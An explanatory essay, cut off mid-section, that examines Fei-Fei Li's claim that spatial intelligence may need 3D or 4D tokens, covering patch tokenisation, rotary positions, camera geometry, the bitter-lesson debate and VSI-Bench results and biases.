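# Does spatial intelligence need three- or four-dimensional tokens instead of two-dimensional image patches?

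## How images become tokens and what a flat image leaves out

Spatial intelligence is the ability to judge where things are and how large they are, work out how a scene would look from another spot, remember a layout, and predict how things will move. It remains hard for vision-language models, which are language models that also take images or video and answer in text. Most of these models cut each picture into small flat squares and turn each square into a token, one of the vectors taken as input by a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large AI models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and cofounder of the company World Labs, argued in a 2025 essay that this flat format makes spatial tasks needlessly hard, and that models may need tokens, context and memory in three dimensions, or in three dimensions plus time.

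Three claims are easily confused here. The strongest is that spatial intelligence requires 3D tokens, which represent a place, surface or object in space rather than a region of one image. A weaker claim is that 3D tokens help. The weakest is that a model must get information about the third dimension somehow, which is compatible with using flat tokens. Telling these claims apart requires some knowledge of what a flat token contains and what it leaves out.

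### Which tasks count as spatial

The survey *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts spatial tasks by what they demand. A question may concern the parts of a single object or the scene around it, and the answer may be a word such as "behind" or a measurement. Some tasks involve a still scene, such as estimating the height of a table in metres, while others require imagining a change. Working out what would be on the right of someone who sat down on the sofa requires an imagined change of viewpoint, and working out the order in which a stack of blocks would fall requires predicting motion. When a model gets several pictures of one room, it also has to remember the layout, and the survey reports that models then contradict themselves about the same scene. *SpatialTree* (2025) adds action, with four layers of ability that run from basic perception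 to the competence of an agent.

Liu, Xue and colleagues found that most "quantitative" benchmark questions test object counting. Counting doesn't require judging distance, so a good score on these questions may be little evidence that a model can measure anything.

### From pixels to patch tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer and its method for turning images into patch tokens. An image of H by W pixels, cut into squares P pixels on a side, yields N = HW/P² patches. For example, an image of 448 by 448 pixels cut into 14-pixel squares has 32 rows of 32 patches, so N is 1,024. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix, the same one for every patch, to get a vector of fixed length. It then adds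 a signal for the patch's position and passes all 1,024 vectors through the layers of the vision encoder, the part that processes images before the language model receives them.

A video is a stack of such pictures, so 32 frames make 32,768 patches. Language models rarely receive that many tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, a small network merges every four neighbouring patch vectors into one token, and the encoder takes video frames two at a time (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). InternVL, another family of open models, compresses the 1,024 vectors for each image tile to 256, and *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) gives a maximum of 13 tiles, or 3,328 tokens, for a large picture.

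| Treatment of 448 × 448 frames | Tokens per image | Tokens for 32 frames | Token pairs for 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-pixel patches, no merging | 1,024 | 32,768 | 1,074 million |
| Four neighbours merged into one | 256 | 8,192 | 67 million |
| Neighbours merged and frames paired | 256 | 4,096 | 17 million |

The last column shows the reason for merging. A transformer relates every token to every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens.

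Merging patches loses detail. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) reports that each final token covers 28 by 28 pixels in Qwen2.5-VL and 32 by 32 in its successor, Qwen3-VL. *ResVision* (2026), by a team called AllSpark, measured how much detail survives within a token's area in the encoder of the newer Qwen3.8. Simple decoders could reconstruct stripes from the final tokens only down to a wavelength of about 42 pixels. With finer stripes, swapping light and dark hardly changed the token. The team also placed between 6 and 20 small shapes along a strip of ten tokens. A linear classifier read the correct count from the tokens every time. The language model counted nearly perfectly when there were fewer shapes than tokens, but was wrong in every case when there were more.

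A failed spatial test is hard to attribute to missing depth, because the failure can have other causes. The model's tokens may be too coarse, which is a problem in two dimensions, or the language model may not use information that the tokens contain.

### Attention works on a set

Attention relates tokens to one another. *Attention and Transformers* (Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides for a Stanford course, explains how it works. Learned matrices turn each token into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the sum of all the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

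This calculation doesn't use a token's position in the list, so shuffling the inputs only shuffles the outputs in the same way. In symbols, F(σ(X)) = σ(F(X)), where F is the calculation and σ is any reordering. Plain attention therefore treats a photograph and a jumble of its patches as the same set of tokens.

Masks and position encodings make the order of tokens matter. A mask sets chosen scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Language models mask everything that comes later in the text, so the fifth word can draw only on the first five. This makes order matter even without a position encoding. The Vision Transformer lets every patch draw on every other, so it uses no mask and relies on its position encoding.

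In *After LLMs*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, Li and Justin Johnson, another cofounder of World Labs, argue that transformers are fundamentally models of sets, not sequences. If they are right, today's models are flat because of the tokens and positions that engineers supply, and attention could use coordinates in a room as readily as coordinates in a picture.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested how much the position signal matters. After five labelled examples per class, their model classified 61.4% of images correctly with no positions at all (a "bag of patches"), 64.2% with patches numbered in reading order, and 64.0% with explicit rows and columns. Naming the main object in a photograph evidently takes little knowledge of where its parts are. The model given only a running number did as well as the one given rows and columns, so it must have learned what it needed about the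 second dimension from data. The team suspects this was easy because the grid was only 14 by 14 patches.

Sceptics of 3D tokens can cite this as a precedent, since engineers left out an assumption about space (an inductive bias) and training made up for it. The precedent is limited, because every training image contains all its rows and columns in the same arrangement, but a single image does not contain its depth.

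### Rotary positions on one, two and three axes

Most current models encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose one pair rotates by 0.1 radians per position. A query at position 3 rotates by 0.3 radians and a key at position 8 by 0.8, and position affects their dot product only through the difference, 0.5. Positions 103 and 108 give the same difference. In general, the score for a query q at position m and a key k at position n is qᵀR(n − m)k, where R is the rotation. Different pairs rotate at different rates, so some respond to small gaps between positions and others to large ones.

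Text needs only one position axis. The image encoders in the Qwen models use two, rotating some pairs of numbers by the patch's row and others by its column. The language model in these systems adds a third axis for video. It gives each token the coordinates (t, h, w), for time, height and width, and assigns each pair of numbers to one axis. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) lists 24 pairs for time, 20 for height and 20 for width. Patches from one image share the same t, so their relative position depends only on row and column. A text token has the same value on all three axes, which makes the scheme equivalent to ordinary one-axis RoPE.

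Time has been harder to encode than the spatial axes. Qwen2.5-VL tied each token's time position to real seconds. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that this produced very large and sparse position numbers in long videos, so Qwen3-VL instead gives the time as text before each group of frames.

These position numbers can override the order of the frames. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) describes an experiment on Molmo2, a video model with one-axis positions. The frames ran backwards in both conditions, but the position numbers followed the backward order in one and the original order in the other. Changing only the numbers reversed the direction of events in Molmo2's answers.

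Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, found that removing patch positions hurt a model's ability to locate objects much more when they did it after training than when they trained the model without them. In the already trained Qwen3-VL-8B, they gave all patches of an image the same height and width positions whenever patches attend to each other. Accuracy at drawing a box around the object that a phrase describes fell from 86.1% to 5.3%, while the average over four sets of spatial questions fell only from 49.7% to 48.6%. They then trained smaller models without those positions from the start. For the 4-billion-parameter version, accuracy on the box task fell only from 86.4% to 85.9%, though it fell about four points when the box had to fit very tightly.

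The trained model could presumably get location information from other sources, since the vision encoder has its own row and column encodings and the language model's mask reveals the order of the patches. Removing a component from a trained model measures how much that model relies on it. Testing whether the component is necessary requires a matched control, which is a model trained in the same way on the same data that lacks only that component. The same caution applies to claims about 3D tokens.

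### A third axis that is time

In papers on video models, the third dimension of 3D patches, 3D convolutions and 3D positions is nearly always time. *ViViT* (2021), an early video transformer, cuts a clip into "tubelets", blocks that cover a small square of the image over several consecutive frames. With blocks of 2 frames by 14 × 14 pixels, 32 frames of our example become 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 tokens. *JVT* (2026), a paper on a transformer that generates video, treats tubelets as the standard design. The paired frames in Qwen2.5-VL work similarly.

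A tubelet records how one patch of the image changes over a fraction of a second, but not how far away anything is. If the camera pans, the same tubelet may start on a chair and end on the wall behind it.

Height and width likewise give a patch's position in the picture, not in the room. Two photographs of one chair, taken from opposite corners of a room, produce tokens whose coordinates have no fixed relation to each other. Even cropping a photograph can change a patch's coordinates, because the crop's rows and columns start again from zero. AllSpark compared a patch in the full image with the identical patch in a crop one-eighth as long on each side. The two final tokens matched so poorly that a search for the right patch succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 100% without cropping.

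### What one picture cannot settle

A camera discards depth before any model receives the image. In the pinhole model, the standard idealisation of a camera, a point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres in front of the camera appears u = fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 500, a plank 1 metre wide that faces the camera from 2 metres away covers 500 × 1/2 = 250 pixels, and a plank 2 metres wide at 4 metres also covers 500 × 2/4 = 250 pixels. Multiplying X and Z by the same number leaves u unchanged, so a pixel fixes the ray a point lies on but not its distance along that ray.

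Changing the token format cannot restore the depth missing from a photograph. A model that makes 3D tokens from a single photograph has to infer depth from statistical regularities, such as doors mostly being about two metres high and near things hiding far ones. A model that has learned these regularities can guess depth well, but it fails on a doll's house, where the doors are much smaller.

A second view makes it possible to calculate the depth Z. If the camera moves sideways by a distance b, the baseline, without turning, the point lands at u′ = f(X − b)/Z. Subtracting this from the first position eliminates X and leaves u − u′ = fb/Z, so Z = fb/(u − u′). With a baseline of 10 centimetres, the plank at 2 metres shifts by 25 pixels and the plank at 4 metres by 12.5, so the two no longer look alike. Precision falls quickly with distance. Underestimating the shift by one pixel puts the near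 plank about 8 centimetres too far away and the far one about 35.

All this assumes that b, the distance the camera moved, is known, but an ordinary phone video does not record it. If the camera moves 20 centimetres in front of the larger plank, the shift is 500 × 0.2/4 = 25 pixels, the same as for the smaller plank with a move of 10 centimetres. More frames do not help, because doubling the size of both the scene and the camera's path leaves every frame unchanged. A model can recover the shape of a room and the ratios between its distances from such a video, but to get those distances in metres it needs a known baseline, a reading from a motion sensor or an object of familiar size.

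The formula also assumes that the scene stays still between the two pictures. If the plank drifts 10 centimetres sideways with the camera, the shift is zero and the formula gives an infinite distance. A system that handles moving scenes therefore has to separate the motion of objects from the motion of the camera.

Geometric information can also be lost later, inside the model. Liu, Xue and colleagues argue that vision encoders learn mainly to match pictures with words, so they retain depth order, orientation and exact distance only weakly. Information missing from the image and information lost in the model need different remedies. The pixels of a single picture don't contain metric scale, so it has to come from another source or from learned regularities. A video from a moving camera does contain depth, up to scale, but it is spread over many patches in many frames, and a model has to extract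 it. Ordinary patch tokens allow this, since the VGGT network recovers depth and camera positions from them.

### Three formats for explicit 3D

A system that has recovered depth, or measured it with a sensor, needs some way to store it.

A point cloud is a set of points, each with three coordinates and often a colour. Inverting the pinhole formula converts a depth image into a point cloud. A pixel at u with depth Z gives X = uZ/f, and a 448 by 448 image gives up to 200,704 points. The points have no natural order, and Hays's lecture slides *“Attention” and “Transformer” Architectures* list PointNet as a network designed to give the same output whatever their order.

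Voxels are the cells of a regular grid in space, the equivalent of pixels in a volume. They give every location a fixed address, which makes it easy to look up its neighbours. They also take a lot of memory and computation. A room of 5 by 5 by 2.5 metres holds 500,000 voxels with 5-centimetre sides, most of which contain air, and halving the side length multiplies the number by eight.

Gaussian splats are soft ellipsoids, each with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. A renderer projects them onto an image plane and blends them to produce a view from any position. World Labs' scene generator Marble builds its worlds from them. Systems usually fit splats to make the rendered views match photographs, so a scene can look right even if its surfaces are somewhat inaccurate.

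### Where 3D information can enter a model

None of these formats has to reach a model as tokens. 3D information can enter a system in five places, and one system may use several of them.

| Place | What changes |
|---|---|
| Token content | The vectors carry depth or shape. At the far end, a token stands for a place or object in space and no longer for a square of one image. |
| Token position | The content still comes from a patch, but the position encoding holds coordinates in a shared scene as well as, or in place of, a row and column. |
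| Training target | The input stays flat. During training the model has to predict depth, camera movement or distances in metres. |
| Memory | The system files what it has observed by location in the scene, for example as frames stored with the camera's position and direction. |
| Output | The model produces points, splats or another explicit scene, which it or another program can then view from anywhere. |

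Only changing what the tokens contain can produce 3D tokens in the strict sense. If a system does well on a spatial task with patch tokens and, for example, a different training target, that is evidence that the task doesn't require 3D tokens, though they might still have helped. Showing that they help requires a system with 3D tokens to beat a matched control that receives the same 3D information in another way.

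## The argument Fei-Fei Li made in 2025

Li's essay *From Words to Worlds* (November 2025) has only a few sentences on tokens. They appear under the last of three research topics at World Labs, after a universal training objective and large-scale data. Li writes that vision-language models and video diffusion models (which generate video by gradually turning noise into pictures) typically turn their data into "1D or 2D sequences", and that this makes simple spatial tasks "unnecessarily difficult". Her examples are counting the unique chairs in a short video and remembering what a room looked like an hour ago. She suggests that "3D or 4D-aware methods for tokenization, context, and memory" may help.

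Li's claim is much weaker than the slogan that AI needs 3D tokens. She states the problem without qualification but hedges her solution with "may", and tokenisation is only one of three places where she would apply it. Her term "3D-aware" is also loose enough to cover an ordinary patch token with a 3D position attached. Her only example, World Labs' video model RTFM, uses frames placed in space as its memory. In a follow-up essay, World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), Li and her team class RTFM among models with no explicit understanding of 3D structure.

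Li also writes in the 2025 essay that leading models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. Results on VSI-Bench, a benchmark of questions about videos of rooms, can confirm or contradict this claim about that year's models.

Li has a commercial interest in arguing that language and video models handle space badly, because that is also a case for her company's products. The company, World Labs, sells creative tools and a developer interface built on Atlas, its model for turning images into 3D worlds. In February, World Labs (2026) announced $1 billion in new funding from investors including the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia. In September, World Labs (2026) announced an agreement under which the company will join AMD and Li will become AMD's chief scientist.

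### Premises and conclusion

Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Vision-language models and video diffusion models take in data as tokens arranged along one or two dimensions.
2. Counting chairs or remembering a room depends on where things are in a three-dimensional space that persists while the camera moves.
3. A model with flat tokens therefore has to work out the three-dimensional arrangement before it can answer.
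4. Tokens, context or memory organised in three or four dimensions would spare the model some of that work.
5. So such methods may help.

Li states the first and last steps, and the middle ones are needed to connect them. The first is slightly inaccurate for video, where tokens often have a third axis, but that axis is time, so the point still holds. The second is hard to deny. The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4, but a large network may learn during training to do the extra work with little compute. 3D tokens also don't eliminate the work, because a depth sensor or another network has to do it first.

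Li likes to use the discovery of DNA's structure as an example. In Lenny's Podcast's *The Godmother of AI on jobs, robots & why world models are next* (2025), she describes how James Watson and Francis Crick deduced the double helix with the help of Rosalind Franklin's flat X-ray photograph, and says nobody could deduce that structure by thinking in 2D. That may be true, but the third dimension came from their reasoning, not from the photograph. The example supports the idea that a spatially intelligent system must represent 3D structure somewhere inside, but not the idea that its input must be three-dimensional.

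### Three readings of the claim

Suppose two models are identical except that one uses patch tokens and the other uses 3D tokens. If 3D tokens are necessary, the patch model's error levels off above an acceptable level no matter how much training data it gets, while the 3D model's error does not. If 3D tokens merely help, the 3D model has lower error with the amounts of data that anyone can collect, but the patch model may catch up with more. The claim that 3D information must enter somewhere doesn't imply that either model has lower error. Both can succeed if each learns about depth, camera movement or real size by some route.

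| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| 3D tokens are necessary | One model with only patch tokens that does spatial tasks as well as people do |
| 3D tokens make learning cheaper or more reliable | Matched controls with patch tokens, given the same 3D information another way, that learn as fast and fail no more often in unfamiliar rooms |
| 3D information must enter somewhere | A model that does the tasks well after training with no depth maps, camera poses, measurements or labels from 3D scans |

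A single model that achieves spatial intelligence with 2D patches would disprove the claim that 3D or 4D tokens are necessary. Repeated failures can't prove the claim, because the next model may have better data. The claim is also doubtful in principle. 3D tokens computed from ordinary frames add only what the network that computes them learned in its own training, and a big enough model that receives the frames could learn the same computation in its early layers. 3D tokens would then be necessary only if no practical training run ever found that computation. This argument doesn't apply to tokens from a depth sensor, which contain measurements that the frames lack.

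The claim about information can instead become too easy to satisfy. Video from a moving camera contains depth up to an unknown scale, so any model trained on it has received a kind of 3D information. The table uses a stricter version, in which someone has to supply the information explicitly.

### Three chairs, two frames

Li's version of the chair task on Lenny's Podcast is to count the chairs in a video of a couple of office rooms. She said an elementary school child could do this and AI could not. The task is harder than it sounds, because office chairs often look alike.

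Suppose three identical chairs stand in a row, 4 metres from the camera's path, at −1, 1 and 3 metres along it. The camera has a focal length of 500 pixels and takes pictures 448 pixels wide, so anything more than 224 pixels from the centre is out of view. From position 0, the first chair appears at 500 × (−1)/4 = −125 pixels and the middle one at 500 × 1/4 = 125. The last would be at 375, outside the picture. After the camera moves 2 metres along the row, the first chair is out of view, the middle one appears at 500 × (1 − 2)/4 = −125, and the last at 500 × (3 − 2)/4 = 125.

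Both frames show two identical chairs at the same two places in the picture. A model that adds up the chairs in each frame gets four, and a model that takes the highest count in any frame gets two. If the wall behind the chairs is blank, it's impossible to tell from the pictures which count is right. The camera could have stayed still and filmed the same two chairs twice, or moved 6 metres along a longer row and filmed four different ones.

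Room coordinates show how many chairs there are. If c is the camera's position, a chair at u pixels and depth Z stands at X = c + uZ/f. The first frame gives −1 and 1, and the second gives 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 + 1 = 3. Two of the four sightings are at the same position, X = 1, so there are three chairs. This is the best case for 3D tokens, which would give the middle chair one location instead of the two it has in the pictures.

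However, the formula needs c and Z. A system that wrongly estimates that the camera moved 1.5 metres will place the second pair of chairs at 0.5 and 2.5 metres, and may well count four chairs. To work out the camera's movement from ordinary video, the system has to recognise the same window or carpet stain in both frames. This is the same matching problem, applied to the background instead of the chairs. A model with patch tokens can use the same clues, since attention can relate the window behind the middle chair in one frame to the same window in the other.

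So the main obstacle here is matching objects across views. Memory is hardly an issue, since two frames of 256 tokens each total 512 tokens. The token format may still matter if patches are too coarse to show the carpet stain or if the model never learns in training to match objects. An experimenter could test this by giving a patch-token model the camera's positions and the chairs' depths as text. If the model then counted correctly, that would show that the patches held enough visual information and that the model had been missing the geometry.

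Fixed room coordinates can also cause errors. If someone pushes the middle chair half a metre between the frames, its coordinates change, and a system that compares only coordinates counts it twice. To avoid this, the system has to follow objects through time, which is the fourth dimension in Li's "4D" remedy.

### The room an hour later

Models fail to remember a room for a different reason, which is that long videos produce too many tokens. At one frame per second, an hour of video is 3,600 frames, or 921,600 tokens at 256 per frame. That makes about 849 billion token pairs, compared with 67 million for a 32-frame clip. A system that can't process that many pairs has to compress or discard some of the video. If it discards the information about a room, it can't remember the room, however many dimensions its tokens have.

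Video generators lose information about a scene much sooner than that. In *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, Woods (2026) describes what Vincent Sitzmann, who leads a scene representation group at MIT, calls the "goldfish problem". In a version of Minecraft generated by a video model, a player could look at a mountain, turn away and turn back to find it gone or changed. On this account, solving the problem will require new architectures that keep a consistent internal map of places that have left the camera's view.

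Three-dimensional organisation can help here by merging repeated views. A room of 5 by 5 by 2.5 metres has 100 square metres of floor, ceiling and wall. With one token for every 10-centimetre square, that is 10,000 tokens, plus some for the furniture, and another hour of footage of the same surfaces adds none. But a system could also build a spatial memory from two-dimensional tokens by keeping 20 well-chosen frames with their camera poses, which would take 5,120 image tokens.

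As Li words the task, a model must also recall what the room looked like an hour ago. A map that overwrites each surface with the latest view would lose the old position of a sofa that someone has since moved. Keeping that position requires recording time as well as place, whether in 4D tokens or in dated frames.

### What follows if transformers model sets

The hosts of Latent Space asked how much of today's model architecture would have to be replaced. Li expected architectures "beyond sequence to sequence". Johnson disagreed with the framing, saying that a transformer is already "natively a model of sets".

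This helps Li's case in one way, because it makes her remedy easy to try. The rotary scheme can use each patch's room coordinates, in metres, instead of its row and column, with no other change to attention. In picture coordinates, the two sightings of the middle chair lie 250 pixels apart, about nine columns of 28-pixel tokens. The first chair in one frame and the middle chair in the other have the same row and column, though they stand 2 metres apart. In room coordinates, the two sightings of the middle chair have the same position, and the two chairs have different ones.

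This also weakens her argument. If the architecture never forced a flat sequence on the model, it is not what makes spatial tasks hard, and moving beyond it may be unnecessary. Nothing in attention stops a model from learning how flat tokens relate in depth, so the difficulty could come from the training data. World Labs itself has kept the transformer. Its *Atlas* (2026) describes one that combines text, images, video and 3D in "a shared spatial context".

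Johnson's remark applies less well to vision-language models, because the causal mask in their language model imposes an order on the tokens. Points in a room have no inherent order, so anyone who feeds 3D tokens to such a model must either choose an order or change the mask.

Johnson treats the format as an open question. On Latent Space, he described a token that represents a chunk of the 3D world as one possible design, but he doesn't regard Marble's Gaussian splats as fundamental. Nearly a year later, in TWIML AI's *World Models and the Future of Spatial AI with Justin Johnson* (2026), he explained why the field still has no established recipe for world models.

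### The bitter lesson and the shortage of data

The most general objection is older than Li's essay. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) argues that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering structure, not the structure that people have already discovered. He bases this on the history of AI, in which systems with built-in human knowledge repeatedly lost out to general methods once there was enough computation. His examples from vision include early methods that searched for edges or "generalized cylinders". His list of things not to build in includes "simple ways to think about space, objects".

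A 3D token is fairly clearly a way to think about space. On Sutton's view, it might help a small model and then hold back a large one, because the assumption behind it isn't always true. For example, as the camera moves, a chair reflected in a mirror shifts in the picture just as a real chair behind the wall would, so a system that places tokens by parallax will wrongly place one there. A model trained on enough flat video could learn the rule for mirrors.

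Li sees value in scale. She built ImageNet, the huge collection of labelled pictures behind modern computer vision, and on Lenny's Podcast she calls Sutton's lesson a "sweet" one. She was answering a question from Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in World Labs. But she considers the lesson "still to be tested" in robotics because of the data. Language models train on words and produce words, but robots have to produce actions in 3D, and web video doesn't contain those actions. Robot data is also much harder to collect.

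She doesn't extend this to tokens, but the likely reply is that Sutton's argument assumes data and computation keep growing. Where data is short, a correct built-in assumption reduces the number of examples needed. Her essay is consistent with this, since she calls for architectures that can use existing images and video at the scale of language-model training. But explicit 3D data is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video, according to World Labs. A 3D format that needs 3D data for training would make the shortage worse, while one that a network can compute from ordinary video might ease it.

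Others have since taken sides. Woods quotes an essay on the bitter lesson in which Sitzmann wrote that "computer vision as we know it is about to go away". Sitzmann expects models that learn from video and action to skip intermediate steps such as 3D reconstruction. In *Why I Don't Work on 3D Anymore*, primecai, a former junior labmate of his, recalls starting out thinking that research should be 3D because the world is. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Bill Peebles, Thomas Dimson and Rohan Sahai of OpenAI credit space-time tokens with giving their video generator object permanence, which means that things continue to exist when out of sight. If they are right, object permanence doesn't require 3D tokens, but a team's account of its own product is not a controlled comparison.

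*The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) is a reply to Sitzmann from a vision lab at Brown University. It mainly argues that 3D is a measurable property of the world, not a hand-crafted assumption, much as a hospital treats a CT scan as raw data. This seems a good defence of 3D data, but it is a weaker defence of 3D tokens, because the lab itself distinguishes the physical quantity from its digital representations, and a token format is a digital representation.

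The lab also argues that models need fewer training examples when the data is 3D. TRELLIS, which generates 3D objects, was trained on fewer than a million of them. The reconstruction networks DUSt3R and VGGT were trained on 8 to 20 million pairs of images and point clouds, whereas image generators need billions of images. These systems do different jobs, so the totals aren't directly comparable. A single point cloud can also supply a depth for every pixel, which is far more information than a caption gives, and the lab acknowledges that DUSt3R and VGGT probably benefited from earlier training on 2D images. VGGT also takes ordinary image patches as input, so any reduction in the data it needs supports 3D training targets but provides little evidence about 3D tokens.

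## VSI-Bench: what models get wrong about rooms seen on video

Li's chair example closely resembles one type of question in VSI-Bench, the benchmark that Yang, Yang and colleagues, including Li, introduced in *Thinking in Space* (2024). VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about 288 videos, each filmed by someone moving a camera around a home, an office, a laboratory or a factory. The videos come from three public collections of 3D scans, which record each object's position and size. The team could therefore generate most questions and answers from templates, and people wrote only the questions about routes.

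There are eight tasks. Four concern the arrangement of a room:

- how many chairs it contains
- which of four objects is closest to the television
- whether the microwave would be to the front-left of someone standing by the sofa and facing the suitcase
- which turns a robot must take to get from the bed to the toilet

In three more tasks, the model measures the longest side of an object, the distance between two objects, or the floor area. In the last, it recalls the order in which four kinds of object first appeared. The rooms are still, so the benchmark doesn't test physical prediction. It also covers only indoor scenes, as Wang (2025) points out in *SITE towards Spatial Intelligence Thorough Evaluation*.

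### How the scoring works

VSI-Bench scores multiple-choice answers as right or wrong and numerical answers by mean relative accuracy. The relative error of an answer ŷ is |ŷ − y|/y, where y is the true value. The score is the fraction of ten limits (50%, 45% and so on down to 5%) that the error is below. If a table is 2 metres long and a model answers 1.76, the error is 12%, which is below eight of the ten limits, so the answer scores 0.8.

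The formula scores counts that are off by one oddly. In the example of three chairs in two frames, the wrong answers of four and two both have an error of 33%, which is below four of the limits, so each scores 0.4. But if a room has two chairs, an answer of one or three has an error of exactly 50% and scores zero.

### People and models in 2024

People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions, with unlimited time and replays. On the same sample, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 48.8% and GPT-4o scored 35.6%. Always giving the most common answer to each task would score 34.0% on the full benchmark, and seven of the twelve open models scored lower.

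People scored between 94% and 100% on the tasks about arrangement and order. Their lead over models was much smaller on measurements, which are hard to judge by eye. Models can also guess some measurements from general knowledge; Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51.5% on object size without any video. On absolute distance, relative direction and route planning, the strongest models hardly beat chance with or without the video.

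### What the wrong answers have in common

Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to explain 163 of its wrong answers, then sorted the errors by hand. About 71% fell into two categories that the team calls spatial reasoning. In one, the model got distances, directions or sizes wrong. In the other, it failed to turn the camera's view into a layout of the room or to imagine another viewpoint. In one video, the camera panned right from a bed to a window, and the model answered that a robot coming from the door to the bed should turn right to face the window, when it should turn left.

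The team concludes that spatial reasoning is the main bottleneck, but its error categories can't separate poor reasoning from a lack of depth information in the input tokens. "Visual perception" errors include only objects that the model missed or misidentified. If a model recognises a sofa and a table but gets no usable depth from its tokens, it will give a wrong distance, and the team will classify that as a spatial reasoning error. In another failed answer, Gemini counted about seven floor planks between a table and a sofa and assumed that each was half a metre wide. It may have been compensating for missing depth, or it may just have been wrong about how wide planks are. The model also explained its answers after giving them, so the explanations may not describe how it reached them.

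### Asking the model for a map

The team also asked Gemini to place the centre of each object on a 10 by 10 grid. They counted the distance between two objects as correct if it was within one grid unit of the true distance. Gemini got 64% right for the closest pairs, 35% for pairs about four units apart, and none for pairs almost a full grid width apart. LLaVA-Video-72B, an open model, fell from 59% to zero as the distance increased. The team concludes that models build a series of local maps but no single map of the whole room.

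This decline is probably the study's best evidence for Li's argument. Neighbouring objects often share a frame, but objects at opposite ends of a room rarely do, so the model has to use the camera's movement to connect frames. Tokens with room coordinates would already include that connection. However, part of the decline comes from the scoring. If a map has the right shape but is 15% too small, two objects 2 units apart will be 1.7 apart on the map, which counts as correct. Two objects 9 units apart will be 7.65 apart, which counts as wrong.

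Maps also helped Gemini answer questions about which object is closest to another:

| What Gemini 1.5 Pro had | Relative-distance accuracy |
|---|---|
| Video only | 46% |
| Video and its own 10 × 10 map | 56% |
| Video and a correct 10 × 10 map | 66% |
| Video and a correct 20 × 20 map | 78% |

These figures appear to come from the sample's 50 relative-distance questions, so a difference of ten points is only five questions. If the gain from Gemini's own map is real, it counts against the idea that the tokens lacked the information, because the map contains nothing that the model didn't get from the video or already know. The correct maps helped more, which suggests that the model loses a lot of accuracy when it works out the layout. Either poor tokens or poor training could cause that loss. Even with the best map, 22% of answers were wrong, but some of those may not be reasoning errors,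 because the map gives the centres of objects while the questions ask about their closest points.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Telling Gemini 1.5 Pro to think step by step lowered its average score by about 4 points. Having it compare several plans lowered the average by about as much, and taking the majority of five answers lowered it by 1.1 points. Scores for object size and room size fell most, by 8 to 21 points. On a general video benchmark, the step-by-step instruction raised Gemini's score from 77.2% to 79.8%.

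If weak logic were the main problem, writing out the logic should have helped. The result therefore supports an input problem more than the error analysis does, but it hasn't held for all newer models. *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instructions to reason step by step raised Gemini 3 Pro's score slightly, from 52.6% to 53.7%, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 36.3% to 29.8%, and suggests that Gemini 3's training already included such instructions. The harm may have had more to do with training than with tokens.

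### Answers that need no video

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much of VSI-Bench a model can answer without seeing the videos. They divided the questions into five parts, trained a language model on the text and answers of four, tested it on the text of the fifth, and repeated this for each part. This training raised the model's score from 24.7% to 42.7%.

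It could do this because the answers follow patterns. More than half of the correct counts are 2, so always answering "2" scores over 50% on the counting task. Dishwashers average 90 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3.4, so a model that has learned this can estimate a dishwasher's size without measuring it.

Training questions made from VSI-Bench's templates teach a model the benchmark's patterns. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its score with video rose from 36.7% to 57.1%, but its score without video rose almost as much, from 25.9% to 44.7%. Much of the improvement could therefore come from better guessing.

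The team's debiased version of the benchmark uses handwritten rules for each task to remove 2,768 questions, or 54%. One rule targets questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their kind. On the remaining questions, the trained model scored 48.7% with video and 32.0% without it. This gap was 12.4 points before the removal and 16.7 after, whereas removing as many questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. Cambrian-S, a video model trained for spatial reasoning, scored 66.1% with video on the original benchmark and 58.3% on the debiased version.

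The lower scores can't be attributed only to less guessing, because the rules also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones. The trained model's blind score of 32.0% suggests that some shortcuts remain.

If a team adds 3D tokens to a model and also trains it on questions similar to those in VSI-Bench, its score can rise a lot even if the tokens don't help. Comparing it with a matched model that uses patch tokens and trains on the same questions would be much fairer, because both models would learn the same shortcuts.

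### Separating description from reasoning

TRACE, the prompting method in *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, makes a model write a description of the room before it answers, without changing the model's input tokens. The description defines coordinates aligned with the walls, records the camera's position and direction over time, and lists every object separately with its size, appearance and estimated position in metres.

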